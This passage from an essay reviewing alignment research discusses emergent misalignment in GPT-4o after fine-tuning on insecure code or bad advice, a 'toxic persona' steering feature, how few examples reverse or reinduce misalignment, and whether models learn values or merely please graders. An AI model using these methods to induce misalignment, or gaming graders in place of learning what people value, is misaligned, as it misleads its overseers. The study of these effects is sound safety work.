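To find out what had changed inside GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features. They took the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most after training on bad data and tested each one by steering, which means adding a feature's direction to the model's activations while it writes. The most powerful feature responds to quotations from morally questionable characters, so they called it the "toxic persona" feature. Steering the original GPT-4o along it raised the share of misaligned answers from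 0 to 57%. Steering the models trained on bad data in the opposite direction suppressed their misalignment.

Picking out one of 2.1 million features takes 21 bits, and choosing whether to strengthen or weaken it takes one more. A direction that GPT-4o had learned in pretraining was enough to change its behaviour across many subjects. The experiment therefore gives some support to the optimists' third premise, that selecting a concept takes far less information than building it.

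Reversing the misalignment also took few examples. After training on insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers 17.7% of the time. Training it on 120 examples of secure code reduced that to 0.1%. Correct health advice worked almost as well, reducing it to 0.5% within 35 small training steps. But the model retrained on health advice still wrote more insecure code than the one retrained on secure code, so the health advice had stopped the bad behaviour from spreading beyond code without fully undoing what the model learned from the insecure examples.

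This quick recovery may not be as general as it looks. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The model at first recovered even faster, within about 40 examples, and the second round of risky advice had little effect. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared and the model could become misaligned again.

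"The longer answer" is one of the rival concepts that can fit human comparisons, and length seems to have had an effect in the fine-tuning data here. The apparent return to good behaviour was at least partly a response to length. Rao and colleagues did not test GPT-4o, so they have not shown that length explains OpenAI's result.

If recovery is as easy as OpenAI found, misalignment may be easy to cause too. If a model represents good and bad behaviour as opposite ends of one scale, and both ends start out equally likely, only one bit separates them. Whatever makes the good end easy to reach then does the same for the bad end. OpenAI's reinforcement-learning experiment comes close to showing this. A model trained with a grader that rewarded accurate answers behaved normally, while one trained with a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers was broadly misaligned.

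In practice the two ends do not start out equal, because developers have already trained GPT-4o to behave well. The pretraining text may also favour one end. Wang and colleagues tested mixtures of correct and incorrect answers in the fine-tuning data. With code, up to three-quarters of the answers had to be insecure before the model became even mildly misaligned, while with health advice a quarter of the answers being incorrect was enough. A model's good behaviour can therefore survive some bad data, but how much depends on the subject. A few bits in favour of good behaviour would not stop someone who set out to reverse it.

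Changing the pretraining text does not seem to give much protection either. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) varied the pretraining text about AI. The model pretrained on more text about well-behaved AI was substantially less misaligned before fine-tuning, but it and the other three models all became misaligned after fine-tuning on risky financial, bad medical or dangerous sports advice.

### Whether good behaviour spreads too

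The optimists' argument depends on narrow training in good behaviour having wide effects, and several groups have now tested this directly. In the largest test, *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI compared models trained with the same amount of computing power. The models received the same data for 95% of training. For the remaining 5%, one model received ordinary training data and the other received conversations about health, with rewards for traits such as honesty and caution. The second model improved on 17 evaluations unrelated to health, including tests of deception and of cheating on programming tasks.

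When Jagadeesh and colleagues drew the 5% from many domains, the model did better than the ordinary one on 44 of 53 evaluations, by an average of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. It did significantly worse on only three. It also held up better when they later trained it to give unsafe medical answers, although they say they have not yet isolated the cause. This is more encouraging than the pretraining result because it suggests that some kinds of training can make a model more resistant to later harmful training.

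In a smaller study, *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) started with a model that had no safety training. They trained it on 1,000 examples, half of them ordinary helpful answers and half careful replies to harmful requests from a single category, such as harassment. The trained models became safer across many categories, including some that the researchers had filtered out of the training data. *Some generalizations of emergent misalignment*, a student project at Harvard, reports a similar preliminary result, in which training on well-judged answers about bioethics improved a model's answers about environmental policy.

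These experiments make it harder to argue that only bad behaviour spreads. They also show that "good" can mean several different targets. Del Pinal and colleagues had another language model revise the training answers according to one of four sets of principles. Three came from moral philosophy: judging actions by their consequences, following moral rules, and acting as a virtuous person would. The fourth told the AI to serve human authority. The harmful requests were the same each time, and all four sets of principles lead to refusing a request for help with shoplifting.

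The models nevertheless took on different outlooks. A model trained on answers revised with consequences in mind agreed more with consequentialist statements than with statements about following moral rules, even though its safety examples covered only one kind of harmful request. The four outlooks are therefore rival concepts. Choosing one of four equally likely outlooks takes 2 bits, which the answers provided, presumably through the reasons in them. A comparison between a refusal and a compliant answer would not have provided that information.

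Jagadeesh and colleagues have other evidence that good behaviour has several parts. They compared the scores of a range of OpenAI's models on many alignment evaluations. The average correlation between evaluations was only 0.11, and the strongest single pattern accounted for 28% of the variation in scores. Both figures would be much higher if one underlying quality decided all the scores. They are still higher than chance would produce, so the evaluations do have something in common, but most of the differences between models were specific to particular evaluations.

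Neither study tests whether a model has learned what people value or what its graders approve of. In both, language models wrote or revised the training material, and the researchers relied heavily on grading to measure success. A model that had learned to satisfy graders in general might also improve on dozens of evaluations.

### A change of 26 bytes

If selecting something a model already knows takes little information, a very small change to the model should be enough. Morris and colleagues tested how small the change could be on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems. They trained far fewer parameters than the 3 million in Thinking Machines' smallest LoRA. Training a single parameter raised accuracy by about 4%, and their main result comes from training 13.

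The method leaves the model's parameters fixed and prepares a few random patterns of change. Training adjusts only how much of each pattern to add, and many parts of the model share settings. Thirteen settings at 16 bits each take up 208 bits, or 26 bytes. Reinforcement learning on these settings raised the accuracy of a model with 7 billion parameters from 76% to 91%. Training the same 13 settings on demonstrations reached only 83%, which fits the argument that demonstrations make a model learn a lot of irrelevant detail.

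A pointer to one of 34 million features takes 25 bits, so 208 bits (26 bytes) could hold eight of them. This does not show that 26 bytes would be more than enough for human values. The reasons involve the starting model, the task and what the 26 bytes measure.

The model could already solve most of the problems. Morris and colleagues suggest that it already had the necessary knowledge and that training mainly changed its style, for example by making it write longer solutions. In another comparison, they report that the same model scored 88.2% before training and 91.8% after training 13 parameters, so the 26 bytes added 3.6 percentage points. Qwen models, which they used for the headline result, needed about a tenth as many trained parameters as Llama models, and Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems. The 26 bytes therefore measure how far a particular model was from doing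 well on a particular test.

GSM8K also has an answer key, which values lack. If the rewards came from raters, we couldn't tell from the size of the update which concept had been picked, because a change that made the model better at pleasing raters could fit into 26 bytes just as easily.

The size of an update is also different from the amount of feedback needed to find it. Someone who already knew the 13 numbers in this update could write them down in 208 bits, but training had to search for them. The model worked through 7,500 problems three times, making four attempts at each problem every time. Those 90,000 attempts could supply up to 90,000 bits of reward, more than 400 times what the update could store.

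### One kind of good or a blend

Steering and fine-tuning can move a model towards its general concept of good or bad, but that concept may be cruder than the one people want. Emergently misaligned models often sound like a stereotype of evil, praising AI supremacy, making sexist remarks and recommending crime. Several of the features that Wang and colleagues found most effective for steering respond to sarcasm and satire. Steering with just one of these features didn't reproduce any fine-tuned model's pattern of bad behaviour. The toxic persona feature, for instance, led to more illegal suggestions without making the model's factual answers worse.

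The good end of the scale may also be a caricature. *Value Entanglement* (Cho, Li and Leshinskaya, 2026) tested whether language models keep different kinds of good apart, as people do when they see that a sentence describes a kind act in terrible grammar. The study used descriptions of 17 actions, from very wrong to very admirable, each written in four versions with increasing numbers of grammatical errors. Human ratings of morality and grammar were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.05, but the correlation was 0.46 in a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. On a scale from −10 to 10, that model gave a grammar rating of −3.77 to a grammatically flawless sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop.

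Some models also confused economic value with morality. The researchers added an irrelevant object, such as a cheap or an expensive watch, to each sentence and asked for a rating of economic value. The Qwen model's ratings correlated much more strongly with the morality of the action (0.73) than with the price of the object (0.24). Ratings from GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, correlated with both morality (0.46) and price (about 0.6). The large closed models did not show this confusion, and among the open models, more parameters did not reduce it.

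Cho and colleagues then removed the part of the models' activations that lay along the direction for morality. This had no reliable effect, so they reversed that part instead. The models' grammar ratings moved closer to people's, and in the Qwen model the correlation between economic ratings and real prices rose from 0.20 to as much as 0.55. The moral direction had evidently been interfering with the other judgements, though reversing a direction is a less precise test than removing it.

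Base models mix the kinds of good in the same way, so the mixing does not come from RLHF. Cho and colleagues suspect that it comes from ordinary language, which uses the word "good" for deeds, meals and sentences. They also think the mixing could help explain emergent misalignment. If bad code and bad deeds lie close together inside a model, training on one could push the model towards the other. They have not tested this yet.

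Moral content distorted the models' ratings of grammar and price, but grammar and price hardly affected their moral ratings, which correlated with people's at 0.91 to 0.99. This gives optimists a reason to think that training could pick out a moral concept reasonably free of other qualities. But the single score in RLHF mixes ethics with accuracy, manners and layout, so training on it could pick out that blend even in a model that has the cleaner concept.
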